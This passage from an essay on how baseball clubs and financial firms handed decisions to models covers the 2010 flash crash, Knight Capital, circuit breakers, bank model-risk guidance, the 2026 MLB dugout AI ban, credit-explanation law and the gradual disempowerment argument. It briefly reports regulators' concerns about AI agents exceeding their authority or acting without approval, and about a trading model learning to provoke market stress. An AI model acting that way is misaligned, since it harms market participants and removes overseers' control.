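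The pause was automatic too. The CME's system checks whether a chain of waiting orders would push the price too far at once, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. If so, it stops all trades but still lets people and programs enter, change or cancel orders. It then sets a single reopening price by auction. The five-second pause gave people very little time to think, but it was long enough for more buy orders to arrive. In 2010, the system stopped trading this way eight times in stock-index contracts and 25 times in agricultural ones.

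In individual shares, pauses made things worse. Many trading firms had programmed their own systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could follow only some of their usual shares. Other firms stopped trading. Sellers then found no real buyers, and some shares traded for a penny, while others traded at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

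The CME's pause applied to everyone at once, so buyers could gather before trading resumed. The firms paused separately, which removed buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving. Each firm had sensibly given its staff a chance to regain control, but together the pauses made the market less stable.

### What caused the 2010 crash?

Kirilenko and colleagues supplied some of the evidence for the official report, and their final paper accepts much of its account. But they found that high-frequency traders did not significantly change how they traded as prices fell, although slower market makers did. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days, so they were unlikely to absorb an order for 75,000. On this evidence, they did not suddenly abandon the market, but people had overestimated how much support they would provide.

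The sell order also looks less decisive because it made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume, and the algorithm sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, as prices recovered. It probably did so much damage because it came quickly, in a market already short of buyers.

In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, with spoofing, or placing large sell orders that he never meant to fulfil. The CFTC said his activity had "directly contributed" to the crash, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing. But according to UC Santa Cruz (2016), a study by the economist Eric Aldrich and his co-authors concluded that the crash could have happened without him. They agreed with the official report about the large order and the nervous market, but gave more weight to delays of up to 90 seconds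 in reporting trades. The report had said data delays were probably not the main cause.

Another explanation is that the links between exchanges failed. Traders normally keep prices in line across exchanges by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) found signs that this trading had broken down. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash. A seller who relied on one exchange was then selling only to the buyers there.

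These explanations can all be partly true. Investigators with a record of every trade were still arguing years later about a few minutes of trading, so the people on duty that afternoon had little chance of working out what was happening in time.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight's failure was simpler. The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, without predicting anything. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

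Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. The function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for small investors' orders. Knight's new code used a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so the firm meant to remove the Power Peg code first. A technician updated seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check the work.

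Some orders for the new program arrived before the market opened on August 1. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the mistake before trading began at 9:30.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them after customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but they could not quickly trace its source because the account collected trades from several places. Knight's main risk-monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

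The technology team suspected the new code and made things worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

After about 45 minutes, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy later. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

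Knight's staff had formal authority over the system throughout and could have disconnected it. But they did not know what was wrong, and the firm had no procedure for when to disconnect first and investigate later. Nobody at Knight agreed with what the software was doing, so their loss of real authority differed from that of a loan officer who trusts a credit score too much.

### Limits before the trade

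Knight was also supposed to have automatic limits. In November 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, which covers brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Their systems must block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The systems must also catch duplicate orders. The chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

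The account where Knight's unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders once the account passed it. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have exceeded $2 million in less than a second, too fast for even a very alert person to react. An automatic block could have prevented most of the loss.

The rule had been in force for months when Knight failed. Its compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them adequate without considering what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, a drafting error he did not notice. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

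Price bands protect the market from errors that a broker fails to catch. A month after the 2010 crash, the SEC approved a trial in which a share that moved by 10 percent within five minutes would stop trading for five minutes. Some bad trades could still happen before the pause. Limit up–limit down, which began to replace the trial system in 2013, blocks trades outside a moving range. For most large companies' shares, the range is 5 percent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105, so the share could not suddenly trade for a penny. If the market stays at one edge of the range for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

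The Brady Commission recommended market-wide trading halts after the 1987 crash, but the thresholds in force in May 2010 were too high to stop that month's crash. Under rules adopted in 2012, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. These two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A 20 percent fall closes the market until the next trading day.

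People choose all these numbers in advance, as they do a lender's cut-off score or a bank's VaR limit. But an exchange's computers enforce these numbers on every firm, so a trader who wants to keep selling cannot avoid them by changing his own model.

### Do halts calm a market?

The five-second pause in 2010 is the most encouraging evidence, though prices might have recovered without it. The evidence from 1987 is less clear. At 12:15 p.m. on Tuesday, October 20, the CME suspended trading in its index futures. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures trading resumed. The Brady Commission thought the halt had helped by keeping most portfolio insurers out of the market. But according to WatersTechnology's *Brady Panel Recommendations Leave Room For Interpretation*, the commission also suggested that trading halts and other barriers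 to reaching the markets had contributed to the fall.

Investors may also rush to sell if they expect a halt to prevent them from selling later. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, uses a theoretical model to study this behavior. In the model, as prices approach the threshold for a halt, they become more volatile and more likely to reach it than they would be without a circuit breaker. Economists call this the magnet effect.

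China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On January 4, the market reached the first threshold and then, within minutes of reopening, the second. The same thing happened on January 7, and the trading day lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rules that night. The two thresholds were so close together that investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended.

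The American halts, which have wider gaps between their thresholds, took effect on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Each time, the S&P 500 fell past the 7 percent threshold but did not reach 13 percent. It finished those days down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 percent, so prices kept falling after some halts and recovered after others. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it. Still, there was no repeat of what happened in China. A halt seems more likely to help when it is short and traders do not expect a much longer one to follow.

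### Trading systems that learn

The selling algorithm of 2010 followed a rule that people had written and could read. Newer systems can learn a trading strategy from data, so the people responsible may not know what the systems will do in a crisis. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and sell together under stress. Portfolio insurance carried the same danger in 1987, but other traders knew its rule. The committee added that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anyone intending this.

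FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, listed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. They included agents acting without a person's approval or going beyond the authority their user meant to give them. The report covered brokers' use of AI in general, so it did not say how common such agents were in trading.

Regulators also lacked information. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage in monitoring how firms used AI. In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the country's regulators for waiting to see what happened and urged them to test how firms would cope with a market shock driven by AI.

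The existing controls would still restrain many of these systems, since a price band blocks a trade at a penny whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned strategy produced the order. But price bands and order limits check one stock or one firm at a time, so they would not show a regulator that dozens of firms' systems had learned to sell at the same moment.

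## Which checks survived and which weakened

A check is any arrangement that lets people detect, stop, correct or replace a model's decisions. Examples include an exchange's price band and a loan officer's right to refuse a borrower the model approves. Both still exist, but the price band applies to every trader automatically, while the loan officer has to decide each time whether overriding the model is worth the effort and the risk to herself.

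Four questions help compare arrangements this different: who can use the check, what that person can see, whether using it puts them at a disadvantage against rivals, and how often anyone has used it.

### Checks inside the organization

The expert who can veto a model's decision in a single case usually knows the most about that case. A baseball manager can see how his pitcher looks, and a loan officer may know that a borrower's employer is about to close. But a veto hurts the organization whenever the model was right, and the person who used it may take the blame. Baseball managers now rarely leave a tiring starter in against their club's advice. The veto has survived better in some kinds of lending. For example, the suppliers who received a slider for adjusting credit limits in 2018 moved further from the model's recommendations.

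Owners still have a much stronger power, because they can dismiss executives, who can replace a model. But baseball owners have mostly used it in favour of models, as when the Red Sox parted with Grady Little and when other clubs hired general managers who understood statistics. Owners see the standings and the payroll, but not the reasoning behind a pitching change. They also know that a club that gives up a good model while its rivals keep theirs will probably lose more games. Banks sometimes drop a model, but often late. JPMorgan's managers went back to their old value-at-risk model only after the London Whale's losses had begun.

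Anyone can see published results such as standings, profits and default rates, but these results are slow to expose a failing model. A lender that counts defaults over a mortgage's first two years must wait two years to know the full default rate on the loans it makes today. Results also reveal less about a model once every competitor uses a similar one.

### Effective challenge

Banks have an internal check that baseball clubs generally lack, a formal duty to have someone other than a model's builder examine the model. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7, sets out how this should work. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

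The regulators distinguished two sources of danger. A model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for something it does not suit, such as a new product or a changed market. Their main remedy was "effective challenge," meaning that informed and objective people analyse a model critically and can get it changed. It depends on three things:

- Incentives: the reviewers should not have built the model or gain from its approval, and their pay should reward critical work.
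- Competence: they need the technical skill to find mistakes and enough knowledge of the business to recognize misuse.
- Influence: they need explicit authority, standing in the bank and support from senior managers, so that somebody acts on what they find.

A bank can easily have one or two of competence, incentive and influence without having all three. Suppose a competent analyst finds a flaw in a trading model, but her boss's bonus depends on the trading desk's profits. She has little incentive to press the point and little influence if she does.

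Under the 2011 guidance, reviewers were to examine a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. Banks were to reject models with severe faults and review every model at least once a year. The regulators also warned that spreadsheets were especially risky and that banks should not rely on a model's users to find its mistakes, since users rarely object to errors that benefit them. Both warnings fit the London Whale affair the next year, at a bank that had its own model review group.

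Under the guidance, banks were also to treat overrides as evidence about the model, recording why people overruled it and how those decisions turned out. If people overruled a model often, or regularly improved on it, the bank probably needed to revise it. Whether overrides improve results is a better sign than how often they happen, because people may often overrule a model that works. The hiring managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study often overruled a useful test, and their choices made the results worse.

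Validation takes time and money, so a bank that does it properly may launch a product later than a careless rival. A regulator that expects every large bank to validate its models removes much of this disadvantage. Internal reviewers also have more influence when managers know an examiner may ask to see their findings.

The regulators reduced that outside pressure on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, still calls for effective challenge by reviewers with expertise, independence and standing. But the agencies dropped the annual review and let the timing of reviews depend on the model. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In the section on monitoring, they no longer ask banks to analyse overrides. Above all, examiners will not criticize a bank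 merely for failing to follow the guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

There is a reasonable case for this change. A small bank with a few simple models gains little from an elaborate yearly review, and the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not need one. A bank may also learn more by studying its most important models closely than by filling out the same forms for all of them. But a reviewer who wants to delay a profitable model can no longer argue that examiners will criticize the bank for ignoring the guidance.

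The agencies' guidance also excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions, because both were changing so fast. A bank's general risk controls still apply to them. American Banker (2026) observed that the exclusion left bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. The agencies said they would ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

Bank examiners, meanwhile, had begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of American banks, published questions and risk categories for examiners to use.

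On November 4 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI in general, which it now calls "super intelligence," a term from a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests judging an AI system by how much harm it could do and how freely it can act, not by how advanced it is. A simple program that can move money may need closer control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

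The OCC's supervisory framework distinguishes two kinds of human control, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and must have both the authority and the practical ability to step in. Knight Capital's staff had the authority in 2012 but lacked the practical ability. The distinction is useful, but the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

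In 2026 regulators asked more about models but made it harder for examiners to insist on changes. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop other recent policies that set a higher standard for criticizing banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### Rules that bind every club

Major League Baseball can change the rules for all 30 clubs on the same day, so no club falls behind its rivals by giving up a useful model.

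Since 2022, a committee of six club representatives, four players and one umpire has voted on changes to the playing rules. The clubs hold a majority. In September 2022, the committee approved limits on defensive shifts even though all four players voted against them.

The limits took effect in 2023. When the pitcher throws, a team must have two infielders on each side of second base, and all four must stand on the infield. If a team breaks the rule, the batting side can choose between the result of the play and an extra ball for the hitter.

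INFORMS highlights very large improvements among some left-handed hitters who had often faced shifts, but individual hitters' results vary a lot from year to year, so league-wide results are a safer guide. In a study INFORMS cites, Lee Kennedy-Shaffer compared the change in left-handed hitters' results with that of right-handers, who had faced shifts less often. The limits on shifts raised left-handers' batting average on balls in play by about nine points, or one extra hit for every 110 or so balls in play.

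Clubs soon looked for ways around the limits. The rule covers only infielders, so some brought the right fielder in close and kept the left fielder deep. Analysts, not coaches, still work out where fielders should stand, but they have fewer positions to choose from.

The ball-strike challenge system that the league introduced in 2026 divides authority differently, because the umpire makes the first call and an automated system decides any appeals. Cameras locate the ball relative to a strike zone fitted to the batter, and the system gives a result within 15 seconds. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed, according to *The MLB’s Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025), a law journal article that describes the pressure towards full automation.

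Players preferred challenges to full automation because challenges kept a human element in the game. In spring training tests in 2025, teams made about four challenges a game and won about half. Batters let roughly 150 pitches go by in a typical game, so the umpire's decision stood on nearly all of them. The baseball writer Jayson Stark, quoted by AARP, called the arrangement "a tribute to human umpires." AARP also reports that the challenges added about a minute to each game.

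Umpires cannot overrule the machine, so they no longer have the final say. They have still kept most of their authority in practice because challenges are scarce. If the league allowed 20 challenges per team, umpires would have much less authority, even with the same software and appeal rule.

The league has also begun to control the data clubs use. Clubs used to hire outside firms to track players in minor-league parks and kept the results to themselves. From 2026, the league chooses the technology and gives all 30 clubs the same data (Front Office Sports, 2025). Some clubs objected that this would discourage innovation. The change limits the advantage any one club can buy, but it may make it easier for every club to rely on models.

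### The dugout ban of July 2026

The league's clearest defence of human decisions came in the middle of the 2026 season, and concerned the tablets it supplies to dugouts.

Major League Baseball began testing dugout tablets towards the end of 2015, and an agreement with Apple the next year made them more widely available. Clubs could load them with their own statistical and strategic reports before a game but could not connect them to the internet on the field, according to TechRadar's *iPad Pro will be the newest teammate in every MLB dugout*. The league removed video in 2020, after the Houston Astros' scheme to steal opponents' signs, and restored it in 2021.

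The tablets also had a custom tab that let clubs open other programs. People familiar with the technology told Eno Sarris of The Athletic that up to a third of clubs had used the tab for advice on substitutions, pitch calling or other in-game decisions (relayed in Sam 2026, *MLB Reportedly Outlaws Use of Dugout iPads to Access AI*). Some clubs entered information during games so that a generative AI model could better predict the opposing pitcher's next pitch or recommend what their own pitcher should throw.

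Adam Ottavino, a broadcaster and former New York Mets pitcher, said the Mets were the main target. He had heard that their program cost several hundred thousand dollars and that people at the club had been "bragging about it a little bit." His account is secondhand, and the Mets did not comment.

On June 11, Morgan Sword, the league's head of baseball operations, sent a memo to general managers, their assistants and video coordinators. He wrote that clubs had gone beyond the tablets' intended purpose by using them for recommendations on "in-game decisions traditionally made by players and coaches." The league switched off the tab on July 15, as the second half of the season began. Sword said the delay would give clubs that relied on it time to adjust.

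The Associated Press' *MLB restricts dugout iPad use to prevent use of AI* (2026) reports that the competition committee reviewed the clubs' use of the tablets and found that they had complied with the rules. Sword objected that software had become involved in decisions that belonged to people. In the passages the news agency published, he did not argue that the advice was poor or that rich clubs had an unfair advantage.

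The appeal to tradition is selective, since owners in 1878 thought players should decide tactics. Coaches later took over many of those decisions, and by 2026 the league counted coaches among the people whose decisions needed protection.

Reactions to the ban were divided. Aaron Judge, the Yankees' captain, called it "just crazy" that teams were making decisions with AI, ABC13 reports. Toronto's manager, John Schneider, found it "a little weird" that such a tool could sway a decision in real time. Arizona's Torey Lovullo said the ban had not affected his club, but that AI was coming to every field and people had "better get on it." Some front-office staff whose job was to innovate were frustrated, while one executive favoured acting early, before anyone used the technology to cheat.

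The ban does not cover preparation before games, so an analyst can still run an AI model in the afternoon and give the manager the results on paper. Advice on one kind of decision for each of the nine opposing hitters in each of the 24 combinations of runners and outs has 216 entries, which would fit on a sheet or two. The Marlins can also keep signalling pitches from the dugout, since they base their first options on pregame analysis.

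A printed sheet, however, cannot reflect that a pitcher has lost his best pitch that evening, as a model with live information might. Someone in the dugout has to notice and decide whether the sheet's advice still applies. The ban therefore protects the manager's judgement about what has changed since the afternoon, which may be where he adds the most.

### Reasons for refusing credit

A baseball fan can see a pitching change and argue about it, but a rejected borrower can't see how the lender decided unless the law requires the lender to disclose it.

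The US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant scored too low or failed the lender's internal standards is not enough.

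The official commentary on the regulation explains how a lender can identify the reasons for a denial based on a scoring model. One method is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed. Applicant B, from the invented scorecard described earlier, had a 10.9 percent chance of default, above the lender's limit of 10 percent. The averages here are also invented.

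| Factor | Applicant B | Average among those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current job | +0.80 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | −1.20 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
| Missed payments | −0.50 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

B's missed payment counted most against him, so the lender's notice would list it first, followed by his debts. He could then check whether the record was right. But the notice would not tell him how close he had come to approval, and the law gives him no right to have a person reconsider his application. If he missed the payment because he was in hospital, he could explain this, but the lender would not have to consider it.

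The duty to give reasons also restricts which models a lender can use, because the lender must be able to identify the reasons for each refusal. The duty still applied in late 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, though it may make an outcome harder to explain. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed narrowing the regulation's protections against unintended discrimination but did not propose ending the duty.

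European law goes further in principle. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

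On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit agency cannot avoid this simply by calculating a score and leaving the decision to the lender. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret.

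The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with poor scores. If only the lender's final step counted as a decision, borrowers would be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not owe an explanation for a decision it had not made.

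In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judges considered who had real authority, even though the lender had formal authority. They did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies. A lender has a good argument that the score is only advice if its staff regularly reach different conclusions, but not if they approve whatever the agency recommends.

In a second case, decided on February 27, 2025, the court ruled that a customer was entitled to an explanation of how another credit agency had actually used her data to assess her. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because the agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. To explain the result, it might be enough to show how different data would have changed it, but a complicated formula would not be enough.

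That would mean telling applicant B he would have passed if his debt payments had taken 27.5 percent of his income instead of 30. This is more useful than a list of reasons because it shows him what to change and by how much. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

European borrowers gained a more direct right on November 20, 2026, when countries had to begin applying a new directive on consumer credit. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a borrower can repay, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation and for a person to review the decision. The right also applies when lenders combine a model with human judgement, so they cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the model's result. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed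 making automated decisions easier to justify when they are necessary for a contract.

### Does it help to stand outside the competition?

The answers to the four questions differ widely across the two industries:

| Check | Who holds it | What they can see | Disadvantage against rivals | Use so far | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over single cases | Managers, loan officers, traders | The case, including soft information | Yes, if the model is usually right | Rarer in baseball, mixed in lending | Weaker |
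| Replacing executives or models | Owners and senior executives | Mainly overall results | Yes, if rivals keep good models | Often against people, less often against models | Intact |
| Published results | Anyone | Wins, profits and defaults, often late | None | Constant, but with no power to act | Less informative |
| Independent validation | Bank reviewers, backed by examiners | The model's design, data and errors | Some delay and expense | Routine at large banks | Weaker |
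| League rules | Major League Baseball | Play on the field, little of the planning | None, since all clubs must comply | Several times since 2016 | Stronger |
| Ball-strike challenges | Batters, pitchers and catchers | One pitch at close range | None | About four a game in 2025 tests | New |
| Trading halts | Exchanges and regulators | Prices | None, since everyone stops | Four days in March 2020 | Stronger |
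| US duty to give reasons | Regulators, courts and applicants | The main factors in a refusal | None among American lenders | Applies to every refusal | Intact |
| EU explanation and review | Applicants, regulators and courts | How personal data led to the result | None among EU lenders | Two leading rulings | Stronger |

Checks have generally held up better when someone outside the competition controls them. The US requirement that lenders give reasons for denying credit predates the modern FICO score and has outlasted the change from loan officers to automated underwriting. A manager's right to ignore the model is older still, but managers who use that right face competitive consequences that legislators and league officials don't when they impose checks.

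The 2011 guidance on bank models is the main counterexample. Regulators do not compete with banks, yet after 15 years they gave up much of their power to insist that banks follow it. They wrote in its replacement that models are "essential to maintaining the competitiveness of banking organizations." A regulator with no stake in the competition between American banks may still worry about how they do against foreign ones. The guidance was also easier to replace than the statutory duty to give reasons, because the agencies could rewrite it without Congress.

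Some checks have also survived among competing organizations. The Texas Rangers removed the tablets from their dugout without waiting for the league, and Sports Illustrated reports that this was becoming more common. Their manager, Bruce Bochy, thought hitters were studying their screens "instead of watching the game." The tablets mostly gave hitters video and data rather than making decisions, and the club expected to play better without them. Clubs that kept their scouts made a similar judgement. Jim Simons, whom nobody at his firm could dismiss, also kept the power to overrule its trading system.

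Internal checks can therefore survive competition if they help the organization win or belong to someone too powerful to punish. The most vulnerable checks are those that burden the organization now and protect it, or other people, from a harm that may come much later. Independent validation is one of these, so it benefits from a regulator's support.

An outside body also has its own interests, which may favour the machine. The league that stopped AI from advising managers had given a machine the final word on disputed pitches a few months earlier. The league sells a contest between people, so it has a commercial reason to keep managers and umpires visibly in charge. Lenders have little such reason, since few borrowers care whether they can watch a loan officer at work. The ban on AI advice is also too new to show how long such a rule can last, since it had been in force for less than half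 a season when the 2026 World Series ended.

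## What the two histories suggest about AI

The managers, scouts and loan officers who lost authority to models could still vote, spend money and look for other work. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis concerns a much larger loss, in which people in general can no longer steer the economy, their culture or their governments. Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, which amount to an argument in four steps:

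1. Large institutions serve people fairly well, partly because they cannot run without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI could do more and more of this work better or more cheaply than people. Organizations that kept people in charge would then lose out to those that did not.
3. People would have less influence over institutions that no longer needed them, whether they tried to use it through their work, their votes or their culture.
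4. Each loss would make the next harder to resist. Companies that grew rich from AI could spend more on shaping laws and public opinion, and a government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

This argument holds even if no AI system intends harm. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

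Baseball and finance provide good evidence about how competing organizations delegate decisions. They provide hardly any about states or culture.

### Workers and customers

Kulveit and colleagues think people get at least as much influence over institutions from being needed as from deliberate acts like voting and boycotts. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and pay for work has made up about 60 percent of it for over a century. Someone can reliably buy a cup of coffee because many workers want to earn money by supplying it, and because the customer has earned some too.

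Inside baseball clubs, people had more influence when they were hard to replace. Miami's young catchers lost the job of choosing pitches to staff in the dugout, while San Francisco's catchers, who had more influence, kept it. Scouts also lost influence at clubs that came to want only the grades they gave players.

But clubs and lenders did not generally treat their customers worse once they relied less on experts' judgement. An automated system approved Louise Beyler for a mortgage that many loan officers would have refused her. Major League Baseball has kept human umpires partly because fans pay to watch a contest between people. An institution can therefore keep serving people as customers when it no longer needs them as workers.

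Neither history can show whether customers would keep this power if most people no longer earned a living from work. Baseball fans and borrowers earned wages from jobs that scouting models and credit scores did not threaten.

### Does a better model make people unnecessary?

The two histories most strongly support the claim about competition. A baseball club or a lender can dislike its model and still keep it, because abandoning it would put the organization at a disadvantage while its rivals keep theirs.

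They also support a less obvious part of the argument, that human judgement can weaken before a model replaces it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in human skills that they think AI will soon replace, which would make the replacement easier. Subprime lenders did something similar when they stopped looking closely at borrowers, and so does the worker in Athey and colleagues' theory, who does less research as the model improves.

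Organizations still needed people as they adopted models. Clubs hired more scouts for years while they were building their analytics departments, and Goldman Sachs needed engineers when it replaced most of its share traders. Hedge fund results also show that competition did not favour models everywhere.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. If AI can do both, displaced workers may have no better job to move to. In their simplified model, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. Thirty years of growth in analytics departments is equally consistent with the early part of that path and with a future in which wages never collapse, so the history of these jobs does not show which will happen.

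### Votes and culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Culture also depended on people, since ideas that badly harmed their believers tended to disappear along with the believers' communities. AI systems might be able to spread such ideas without human believers.

Baseball offers almost no evidence on this, except that its fans like watching people. Finance offers slightly more. American banks' resistance to stricter capital rules fits the claim that economic power can turn into political power, but banks have long lobbied governments and do not need AI to do it.

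Other histories would be better tests. Raymond Douglas, who wrote the original paper with Kulveit and colleagues, has since suggested studying company rule in India, the fairly peaceful decline of the British aristocracy, and Norway, which has oil wealth but has not become a state that simply lives off it. These cases differ in how much a government or ruling class depended on other people, which cannot be studied in a baseball club.

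### Does each loss lead to another?

Some losses of authority in baseball and finance made later ones more likely. A club has less reason to let a catcher choose pitches if he has had no practice at it, and German banks had a financial reason to keep their own risk models once they had adopted them.

But people also reversed some of these changes. The league restricted defensive shifts and switched off the AI advice in its dugouts. European borrowers gained the right to have a person review automated loan decisions. The league office and the courts kept their authority when managers and loan officers lost theirs.

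Kulveit and colleagues' fourth step is about this kind of spread. The officials, legislators and judges who restored some human control did not depend on a scouting model or a credit score. If AI also wrote their briefings, paid for their campaigns and advised them on what to allow, they might be less able or willing to step in. The two histories cannot show how likely this is, because none of the models in them was used in these ways.

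### From narrow models to general AI

A run expectancy table can show how many expected runs a team gives up by bunting, but it cannot suggest a trade, write the report recommending it or answer the owner's questions about it. General AI can attempt all three tasks. Authority in baseball passed mainly to the analysts who could build and read the models, and those analysts may now lose authority to AI in the way scouts lost it to them.

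An owner could ask one AI system to analyse a trade, another to review the analysis and a third to advise on whether to approve it. The review might be much less useful than it looks if the first two systems share blind spots. Suppose 10 of every 100 analyses contain a serious mistake, and an independent reviewer catches eight of them, leaving two. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the first system might miss five of the 10 for that reason and catch four of the other five, leaving six, although the owner would see the same number of approvals for each trade.

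The earlier models also had written targets, such as runs or defaults within 24 months, and people could eventually judge a model by its results. People use general AI for work such as planning a strategy or drafting a policy, where there may be no agreed way to measure success. General AI can also defend its recommendations. A manager in 2003 could leave a binder of statistics unopened, but an AI adviser can respond to each objection a manager raises, whether or not its answers are right.

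Other differences could help people keep control. A credit score can't record that a borrower missed a payment because he was in hospital, but a loan officer can tell a general AI system this in a sentence. The system that managed the Oakland Ballers for a night could have considered the catcher's headache if someone had been able to mention it. People have more reason to collect soft information when a model can use it.

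General AI might also make other models easier to oversee. A supervisor who cannot read a bank's 100 risk models could use AI to search them for estimates that look too low, and an owner with no training in statistics could ask it to explain a projection. An organization's leaders might then regain some real authority from their specialists. They would still need a way to tell good advice from bad, which used to be the specialists' job.

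### How much have financial firms delegated?

Most financial firms say they still keep people in charge of important decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, received responses from 196 firms, 105 of which answered detailed questions about AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as give answers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80 percent of the 105 firms had deployed agents, and all of those used them to support people's decisions. At 46 percent of firms, agents could act within set rules. At 22 percent, they could act with some independence but needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement.

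No more than 9 percent used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments, or expected to within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. This presumably refers to newer AI systems, since ordinary algorithms have traded on their own for decades.

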